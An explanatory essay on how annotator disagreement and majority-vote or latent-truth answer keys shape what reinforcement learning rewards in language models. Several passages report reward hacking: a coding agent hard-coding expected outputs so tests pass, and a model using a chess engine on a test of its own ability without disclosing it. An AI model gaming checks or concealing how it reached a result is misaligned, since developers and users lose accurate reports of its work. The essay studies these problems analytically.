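# How contested or ambiguous ground truth changes what reinforcement learning learns to exploit

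## Rewards, answer keys and the items people disagree about

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it once a model can write fluently and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful or more often correct. The scores usually rest on human judgments or stored answers that the developers treat as correct. Researchers call these labels *ground truth*. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) more cautiously describe ground truth as "assumed correct labels".

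On some items, competent people read carefully and still give different answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that in two public preference data sets, more than 30% of examples contain some disagreement. Training still needs a number for every response. How developers turn the disagreement into that number affects what a model learns from contested items and whether it can collect reward on them without doing anything people value.

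### Policies, rollouts and rewards

The model in training is the *policy*. For any prompt, it gives each possible response a probability. A response sampled from the policy during training is a *rollout*, and its score is the *reward*. Most reinforcement learning for language models treats the prompt as the situation and the whole response as a single action, so all the algorithm does is raise the probability of some responses and lower that of others.

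In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people, though indirectly. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a question about who is president of South Africa. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this could have changed, and the annotator preferred that response. From many such comparisons a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give any single response a number r. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

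P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. When one scores a point higher, it is preferred about 73% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the predictions. The formula also uses the same r for all annotators. Once fitted, the reward model replaces the annotators and scores rollouts that no person has looked at.

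Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, usually a program. The verifier compares the rollout with an *answer key*, the single stored answer for that item, or runs it against a set of tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. The method is best suited to mathematics and programming, but even there the verifier can be wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that a program that matches text strings may reject "0.5" when the key contains "1/2".

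Many RLVR systems update the policy with an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt it draws a group of G rollouts (64 in the original experiments) and computes an *advantage* for each one:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A positive advantage raises the probability of that rollout and a negative one lowers it. Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, dividing by the group size as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does, is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = √0.1875, or about 0.433. The successful rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the other three has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Code that divides by three instead of four gives +1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs and the same ratio.)

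A reward of 1 produces a smaller advantage when more rollouts earn it. If three of the four rollouts had earned it, each would have had an advantage of +0.58, and the one failure would have had −1.73. When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of the responses were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes. The formula uses only the rewards, so the algorithm reinforces whatever the scoring procedure accepts, whether or not it is true.

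Training of either sort usually includes a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty's weight, β, sets how much extra reward a departure must bring to outweigh the penalty, which limits how far a faulty reward can move the policy.

### Reward hacking, and the standard it assumes

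*Reward hacking* means gaining reward in ways that do not serve what the reward's designers meant it to measure. The standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is a boat-racing game in which the trained boat circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track. A current example, described in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), is a coding agent that writes the expected outputs into its program so that the automated tests pass. Developers' own reports on recent frontier models still record such behaviour, according to *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026). The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic may do it far less, if the report covered in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026)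 is right.

Formal accounts distinguish between r\*, the reward that reflects what the developers want, and r̃, the score that training uses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap, and describes hacking as optimisation that shifts probability towards responses that maximise r̃ while r\* gets worse. When each reward is either 1 or 0, a *false positive* is a bad response that earns the training reward (r̃ = 1, r\* = 0), and a *false negative* is a good response that does not (r̃ = 0, r\* = 1).

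Both terms need an r\*, and somebody has to choose it. Gupta and Joshi note in passing that a correct sum reached through faulty steps deserves its reward if the designer wants correct final answers, but is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) reports a small experiment in which a prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a chess test measured "your ability" to play. The model had access to a chess engine, used it in 20 of 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. When he added a definition of the phrase as what the model can work out for itself, it used the engine in 0 of 5 attempts. But the second prompt also told the model plainly to rely on its own mind, so it might have stopped only because the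 instruction was clearer. The model's silence about the engine is also harder to explain if it thought using the engine was allowed.

Researchers who study reward hacking also disagree about it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that five of its authors independently graded 120 samples and all agreed on 85. Nearly all the other 35 were split between neighbouring grades, and only one received both a 0 and a 2. Judges can agree well on clear cases and still disagree about what separates a mild hack from none.

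### Errors, double meanings and differences of taste

Annotators who give different answers may be doing quite different things, and the same tally of votes can hide any of them.

Sometimes annotators disagree because one of them made a mistake. A *label error* is a label that its annotator would withdraw on reflection. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) based a procedure on this definition. Four annotators judged whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false, or does neither, and gave a reason each time. At least a month later, they reviewed all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. One item paired the statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator who had marked the claim as following from the statement rejected that label on review, as did everyone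 else. Another had marked the claim as contradicted because the statement gives the price in cents. This annotator also withdrew the label, although two of the other three found the reasoning acceptable.

A changed label is weaker evidence of a careless mistake than it seems. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the person whose labels served as the reference relabelled 232 camera frames for visibility after three months and changed 54% of the labels. But among the 161 frames that had a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class of the earlier choice. The changes seem to come more from an unclear boundary between "cloudy" and "obscured" than from carelessness.

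An *ambiguous item* is one whose wording allows more than one valid reading. Asked how many people live in New York, one annotator writes about eight and a half million, for the city, and another about twenty million, for the state. Neither has anything to withdraw. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a data set on toxic comments, went back over their disagreements and marked some as cases where a colleague's different answer was equally correct. A single answer key cannot hold both figures for New York, and Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, argue that question-answering benchmarks with one stored answer therefore give unsuitable training signals on such questions. The missing answers may cost little to find: *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) observes that sets of several correct answers arise naturally when annotators disagree. (Usage varies here. Harvey,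 Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, keep "ambiguity" for unclear instructions to annotators, and call it "impossibility" when the item itself contains too little information.)

People can also understand an item the same way and want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of one user who likes a detailed answer and another who finds it too long. In a higher-stakes case, mental-health experts who rated AI responses for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, which neither averaging their ratings nor clearer wording would reconcile. Other annotators have no real preference and answer only because the task demands it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends excluding such answers or giving them less weight.

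### Six votes against four

Suppose that ten annotators judge one item, and that six choose answer A and four choose answer B.

The count alone does not show why people disagreed. Four of the ten may have misread the item. It may have two readings, with A right on the more obvious one. Or all ten may have understood it and divided six to four as a matter of taste. There may even be no right answer to find. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a paper on whether language models can tell which conditions a program can check, concedes that reasonable annotators would split on some of its contested cases and that no fact of the matter exists for them.

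Developers generally store one answer anyway. Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that items in their data were genuinely ambiguous, yet needed a single label for whatever came next, and a common way to get one is to keep the majority's choice. So the key becomes A. A verifier now rewards A and gives B nothing, and whether it has made a mistake depends on the standard:

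| What the designer wants | Response A, rewarded | Response B, not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | correct | correct |
| Only B | false positive | false negative |
| Either answer | correct | false negative |
| A question back about which reading is meant | false positive | correct |

The verifier behaves identically in all four rows.

Reward hacking depends on the standard in the same way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

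J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, while the owner would count them as 1 and 2. The true reward is clear here because the owner's values define it. But the paper acknowledges that its inequality for hackability is symmetric between the two rewards. If J₁ rewards answer A and J₂ rewards answer B, any shift of probability from B to A raises J₁ and lowers J₂. The pair is therefore hackable, but the inequality doesn't determine which reward is the proxy.

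Hackability establishes only that a harmful change of policy is possible, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that this leaves open how the trained policy performs. Laidlaw and colleagues give a definition based on that policy, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. By this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

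This definition is less severe, and it can be too lenient on contested items. Imagine 100 questions, of which 90 are uncontested and 10 split people between A and B, with A as the key for all ten. The reference policy gets 60% of the uncontested questions right and answers A or B with equal probability on the split ones. Someone who thinks B is right would give it 54 + 5 = 59 points, and would give a policy that matches every key 90 + 0 = 90 points. Because the second score is higher, the policy doesn't count as hacking under this definition, even though by this person's standard it has gone from half right to entirely wrong on the ten disputed questions.

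The effect of the 6–4 split on a policy in training depends on how the four minority votes are converted into a reward. The split might merely slow learning, as random scoring errors mostly do in the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey. It might push the policy to answer A almost every time, even though four in ten people would have chosen B. Or the policy might find and exploit a feature of its responses that earns the reward on items like this one, regardless of the merits of A and B.

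## Why annotators disagree and how often

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines individual annotators' votes in two datasets of response pairs. The datasets' creators had previously published only one combined label per pair, but they helped the researchers obtain the individual votes. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four annotators compared the responses in each pair, chose one or a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including some that its creators had left out of the public release because annotators disagreed too much. Three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between the responses' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as significant.

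"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" counts a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one had a significant preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses. HelpSteer2 therefore has fewer disputes, but a larger share of them are strong disagreements. The scoring method may explain some of this, since a two-point gap on a five-point scale counts as a significant preference in HelpSteer2 and is easy to produce.

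### Ten causes of a split vote

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each data set and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. One pair could have several causes.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length (verbosity) | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
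| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, so a typical disputed pair had one or two causes. Length was the most common cause. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. Another told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server and the other displayed the database's command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request.

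Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotator error. The last row of the table counts mistakes in the responses, so it does not contradict them. An annotator who overlooked a false statement would probably withdraw the vote on learning of it, which makes the vote a label error, but one who noticed the statement and thought it trivial would stand by the vote.

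Three of the authors checked the coding by labelling 50 new pairs from each data set. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is moderate, but higher than the annotators' agreement on which response they preferred (a weighted kappa of 0.27 and 0.39). Length is probably the leading cause in both data sets, but the order of the smaller categories is less certain. Even when based on 100 pairs, a percentage in the table could be off by up to ten points.

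The same people may also disagree about different items when the task changes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge 720 items both by rating each response from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two responses. Two students judged each item. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart, and the ambiguous items barely overlapped between the two formats (0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). They conclude that the difficulty depends more on task design than on the item.

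That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Two students can disagree about how good both responses are and still agree on which is better, so the formats may produce disagreement on different items. Also, no one repeated the same format, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from people's ordinary inconsistency.

### Preferences that people form on the spot

Annotators can be very inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same response pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" judgments changed so much that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

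If each person picked a favoured side 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, they would make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, ignoring ties). Ten people who each favoured A at that rate would all vote for A only about 11% of the time, and A would get six votes or fewer about 12% of the time. A 6–4 vote can therefore come from ten people with the same preference.

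RLHF assumes that annotators have preferences, that the task captures them, and that combining the votes recovers the signal. Other critics mostly dispute the last assumption, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute the first two in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion from whatever the wording brought to mind. They accept that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better, but they are concerned about judgments on values, harm and other matters that annotators may never have considered.

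The researchers tested the idea on two existing data sets. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and some rated an identical response more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for the same prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 had no real preference behind them, 14 reflected preferences constructed on the spot, four looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions cover only the inconsistent cases, so they do not show what share of all PRISM ratings lack a real preference.

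The second data set comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

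They then asked whether removing inconsistent raters would change the labels. For each rater, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that rater's ratings. They split the raters at the median ratio and repeatedly drew groups of five, calling a prompt harmful if most of the group rated it above 50.

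The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. According to its appendix, the label changed for 17 of 150 prompts, or about 11%, when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and for another 11 when only the less consistent half voted. Adding the two gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. If so, 11% is the better estimate of how often filtering changes the label.

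It is also unclear whether the filter removes noise. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent raters. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who carefully separates mild requests about self-harm from dangerous ones will look inconsistent because their ratings vary a lot within that theme, while someone who condemns them all will look consistent. The filter may partly replace one group's views with another's. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

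Li and colleagues interpret the same ratings as evidence of real differences between people. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated annotators tended to give lower ones. Some of the disagreement is therefore systematic, but such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact.

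### Doctors marking against a majority

Experts disagree too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an AI system's answer to a health question met a stated criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of them. Nearly all cases had two graders, and graders said yes 77% of the time overall. Two people saying yes at random at that rate would split on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

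A separate panel of physicians marked the kind of uncertainty in each question in a subset of 8,526 cases. Graders split on 28.0% of the cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% of those where the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% of those where the panel saw no uncertainty. Clearer questions might therefore prevent some disputes, though these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining variation comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

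Disagreement of this sort limits how well even an expert can score against an answer key. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 chest X-rays for which five radiologists had each recorded whether various conditions were present. They took the majority's answer as the key and scored three other radiologists against it. The three matched the key about 95% of the time on average when the five had been unanimous, but only about 63% of the time when the vote had been 3–2.

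A simple model that treats each expert as a biased coin shows why experts can score poorly against a majority-vote answer key. If a share p of experts gives the majority answer, another expert from the same population gives it with probability p, so that expert's expected accuracy is also p. The chance of an expert matching the key on at least 80 of 100 items is about 1.6 in 100,000 when p = 0.6 and 99% when p = 0.9. On an item with a 6–4 vote, an equally competent expert would be marked wrong about 40% of the time. An AI model that always gave the majority answer would outscore the experts on such items without being any better at medicine.

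Differences in skill are also harder to see on contested items. When detecting medical devices in the X-rays, Google's Gemini 3, since superseded, was 72% accurate on unanimous items, while the radiologists were 98% accurate. On items with a 3–2 vote, the model's accuracy was 62% and the radiologists' was 67%. A reward based on the 3–2 items would barely distinguish the model from the specialists.

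### What a dissenting vote means

The developers' reason for collecting votes partly determines whether the four votes for B in a 6–4 split are mistakes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play.

In the first, *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, this way, writing that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They also used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. Under extension, the correct answer is the one the designers would have chosen. If that is B, the six people in the majority are wrong, and the designers are free to overrule them.

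Annotators' votes can also be evidence. Suppose most annotators choose A and 40% choose B. If they are judging a fact, such as whether a statement is true, the votes for B are evidence against A. The majority label may still be reasonable, since the majority of a group of independent judges is more likely to be right than any one of them, provided each is right more often than not. If the annotators are reporting what a community thinks, the votes for B are part of the answer. An answer key that contains only A then misrepresents the community's opinion, even if every annotator was careful.

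Under *authority*, annotators have some right to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and argues that they have this right only if they are a random or representative sample. The four who chose B were outvoted, but they made no mistake. Majority rule may be a fair way to settle the matter, especially if the same people can win on other questions, but defending it requires a moral argument rather than a statistical one.

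Developers often leave annotators' role unclear. InstructGPT's instructions asked annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that annotators could read this as asking for company policy, community standards or their personal opinion, and suggests that this confusion may partly explain low agreement. Developers who treat agreement as a sign of quality also assume that there is a single standard for annotators to converge on. That assumption suits extension and factual evidence, but representative annotators with different values should be expected to disagree. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For example, annotators might give evidence on whether a response is accurate and vote on whether it is too long.

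### Disputes that a policy can influence cheaply

Many of the disputes that Zhang and colleagues catalogued concerned features that a policy can change in almost any answer without knowing more about the question, such as length, headings and warmth of tone. Even two refusals can differ mainly in manner, and 20% of the disputed MultiPref pairs involved choosing between refusals. A habit of writing longer answers can affect the reward on nearly every prompt, whereas reading a difficult X-ray correctly takes skill that the policy may not have and affects the reward only for that image.

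When annotators disagree about length, a policy can gain from making its answers generally longer or shorter only if the votes favour one direction overall. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research found an overall preference for longer responses in RLHF data, even though individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. If six in ten annotators prefer the longer answer on each of many prompts, and developers keep only the majority's choice, the longer answer wins every time. The policy can then learn to write long answers for everyone, including the four in ten who wanted shorter ones.

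## Inferring one hidden true answer from many annotators

A majority vote gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Developers who want one answer per item can instead use a latent-truth model, which estimates the answers and each annotator's reliability together. The approach comes from medical statistics. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often individual observers made errors in patient records, although nobody knew the true entries. Many later methods extend their model, and in 2026 researchers applied it to preference training for language models.

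Models that infer one hidden true answer from many annotators do well when annotators disagree because some of them are wrong, but when they disagree because they want different things, the same calculation can turn a 6–4 vote into near certainty that the six are right.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The model assumes that each item has one correct label, which nobody observes. It describes the votes with two kinds of unknown number:

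- p(k), the class prior, is the share of items whose correct label is k.
- Cⱼ(k, l) is the probability that annotator j answers l when the correct label is k. Together, these probabilities form annotator j's *confusion matrix*.

With two labels, A and B, the matrix records how often the annotator recognises each. It can therefore describe someone who rarely misses an A but often mistakes a B for an A. A simpler version, the one-coin model, gives each annotator a single accuracy for all labels.

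The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that, given the correct label, one annotator's answer carries no information about another's. Under this assumption, two people may agree because both recognised the right answer, but not because they share a blind spot or a taste. The model can therefore multiply the probabilities of the separate votes.

Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM) to estimate both the correct labels and each annotator's error rates, since they knew neither. EM alternates between estimating the error rates from the current estimates of the labels and working out the most probable labels from those error rates. The tutorial *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives the formulas. Here, lᵢⱼ denotes the label that annotator j gave to item i.

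The expectation step uses the current p and C to calculate qᵢ(k), the probability that item i's correct label is k:

qᵢ(k) = p(k) ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(k, lᵢⱼ) / Σₘ p(m) ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(m, lᵢⱼ)

The products run over everyone who labelled the item, and the sum over all possible labels m. The maximisation step then treats these probabilities as fractional counts and estimates p and C again:

Cⱼ(k, l) = (sum of qᵢ(k) over items that j labelled l) / (sum of qᵢ(k) over all items that j labelled)

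p(k) = average of qᵢ(k) over all items

The two steps repeat until the estimates converge. No round makes the observed votes less probable under the model, but the process can stop at a local optimum rather than the best solution overall, so the starting point matters. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) starts from the vote shares.

The procedure never checks a label against anything outside the votes. An annotator's estimated accuracy is their rate of agreement with a weighted consensus that includes their own votes.

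### One good annotator against two weak ones

Suppose that labels A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. Three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whichever label is correct. The first votes A and the other two vote B.

If A is correct, the first annotator is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, the probability of the same votes is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The posterior probability of A is therefore

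0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

The model chooses A although the majority chose B. Raykar and colleagues show that the calculation is a weighted vote when the probabilities are written as log-odds. In the one-coin case, an annotator with accuracy a has weight ln(a / (1 − a)). The weight is 2.20 for an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 for an accuracy of 0.6, so it takes six of the weaker annotators to outvote the stronger one. The weight is zero at an accuracy of 0.5 and negative below that, where a vote for B counts as evidence for A.

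### Difficulty, features, spam and pairs

The basic model gives an annotator the same error rates on easy and hard items. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for each item in a model called GLAD. It sets the probability that annotator i labels item j correctly at

1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

where α is the annotator's skill and β is the item's easiness. Someone with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, even the best annotator is reduced to guessing.

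Raykar and colleagues also used the content of each item, training a classifier on features of medical images. At each round of EM, they combined the classifier's prediction with the radiologists' votes, then used the resulting probabilities as labels to train the classifier further. A radiologist's vote can therefore lose influence when it conflicts with what the classifier has learned from similar images, as well as when it conflicts with colleagues' votes.

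Paid annotators sometimes answer without looking at the item. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model of annotators who choose bad labels to maximise their pay. In the model, an annotator either gives the correct label for an item or "spams", which means picking a label out of personal habit, such as nearly always clicking the first option. The model estimates how often each person spams.

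Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, carried the idea over to comparisons, which makes their model, Crowd-BT, the closest of these to RLHF. It starts with the Bradley–Terry probability P that the first response beats the second, and gives each annotator j a reliability ηⱼ:

P(annotator j prefers the first) = ηⱼP + (1 − ηⱼ)(1 − P)

An annotator with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 prefers the opposite of what the scores predict. Because all annotators share one set of scores, the model can represent a person who consistently likes shorter answers than the others do only as someone with a low η.

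### How much the models improve on a majority vote

These models have beaten majority voting in several tests with an independent standard. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

| Test | Measure | Majority vote | Latent-truth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated images, half of them hard (Whitehill and colleagues) | Correct labels | 88.8% | Dawid–Skene 91.6%, GLAD 95.5% |
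| 160 photographs of smiles (Whitehill and colleagues) | Correct labels | 71.9% | GLAD 78.1% |
| Mammograms, one simulated expert and seven simulated novices (Raykar and colleagues) | AUC of inferred labels | 0.872 | 0.967 |
| 75 breast lesions, four real radiologists (Raykar and colleagues) | AUC of inferred labels | 0.937 | 0.944 |
| The same 75 lesions | AUC of the trained classifier | 0.828 | 0.879 |

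The largest gains come from simulations in which a few experts work among many weak annotators. Whitehill and colleagues say their simulation had 25 good labellers for every bad one, but a majority vote of 50 labellers in that ratio would almost never be wrong. Their reported 11.2% error rate for majority voting fits the reverse ratio, with about two good labellers in 50. In the mammogram test, Raykar and colleagues generated the votes from their own model of annotators, so the model's assumptions held exactly.

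Gains on real votes were smaller. For the smiles, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked for a muscle movement around the eyes that distinguishes smiles of enjoyment from social ones. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 125 of the 160 photographs, while majority voting matched on 115. Labelling every smile as social would have matched on 102. For the breast lesions, where biopsies gave the true diagnoses, the inferred labels were hardly more accurate than the majority vote, although the classifier trained alongside them improved more.

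Simulations can also make these methods look better than they are by making errors too random. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, collected real mistakes from 67 workers and found that people confuse particular classes with each other. Annotation looked much more efficient when simulated workers' errors were spread evenly across classes than when they followed this realistic pattern. Liao and colleagues add that no method of inferring the truth is best in general.

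Still, there is a strong case for latent-truth models on questions of fact. A biopsy result or a muscle movement does not depend on what annotators say, and a weighted vote can recover it even when most of them miss it. In the simulation with one expert and seven novices, weighting every vote equally would have preserved the novices' mistakes.

### Six of one outlook and four of another

Suppose the same ten annotators are all careful, and that six share one outlook while four share another. They label many items, and all ten agree on half of them. On the other half, the six always give one answer and the four always give the other. The group that chooses A varies from item to item, but on the item of interest the six choose A.

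Apply the one-coin model, with even priors, and start from the vote shares. The consensus answer then has a probability of 1 on the agreed items, and the six's answer has a probability of 0.6 on the contested ones. Each annotator's accuracy is the average probability of the answers that annotator gave:

- Each of the six: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8
- Each of the four: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7

The odds in favour of A on the contested item are now

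(0.8 / 0.2)⁶ × (0.3 / 0.7)⁴ = 4,096 × 0.0337 ≈ 138 to 1

which is a probability of 99.3%. The next round uses this figure in place of 0.6:

| Round | Accuracy of each of the six | Accuracy of each of the four | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 60% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.504 | above 99.9999% |

The model estimates the four annotators' accuracy at about 0.5, the same as coin flipping, although they never answered carelessly. Their votes then have almost no weight on any other item either. If all four vote for B on a new item and only one of the six votes, choosing A, the model gives A a probability of more than 99%.

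The result is worse if the two groups disagree on more than half the items. The four then have an accuracy below 0.5, so their votes for B raise the probability of A. Whitehill and colleagues present this reversal as a strength of GLAD because it recovers useful information from people who are malicious or have misread the instructions, but it also reverses the votes of people who understood the instructions and hold a different view.

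Group size alone decides which outlook wins. The model could also fit these votes by treating the four annotators as perfectly accurate and the six as guessing at random. But any particular result of six coin flips has a probability of 1/64, compared with 1/16 for four flips, so the votes on each item are four times more probable if the four are guessing. If the developer had hired six people of the second outlook and four of the first, the model would have assigned the same near certainty to B.

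GLAD's difficulty term doesn't necessarily help. The model could set β close to zero on the contested items, which would treat all ten annotators as guessing and leave A and B about equally likely. But if all ten are guessing, any particular set of votes on an item has a probability of only 1/1,024. If nothing restrains the parameters, the votes are far more probable if the contested items are moderately hard and the six annotators are skilled enough to get them right but the four are not. Whitehill and colleagues use priors that discourage extreme values, which would soften this conclusion, but the model still couldn't represent two acceptable answers.

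The trouble comes from the model's assumptions that each item has a single correct label and that votes are conditionally independent given that label. Independence fails here because if you know how one of the four voted on a contested item, you know how the other three voted. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that independence is "not true in general" even for radiologists, since nearly all of them recognise an advanced cancer. Annotators who share mistakes cause the same problem as annotators who share values, and so do AI judges that make the same errors.

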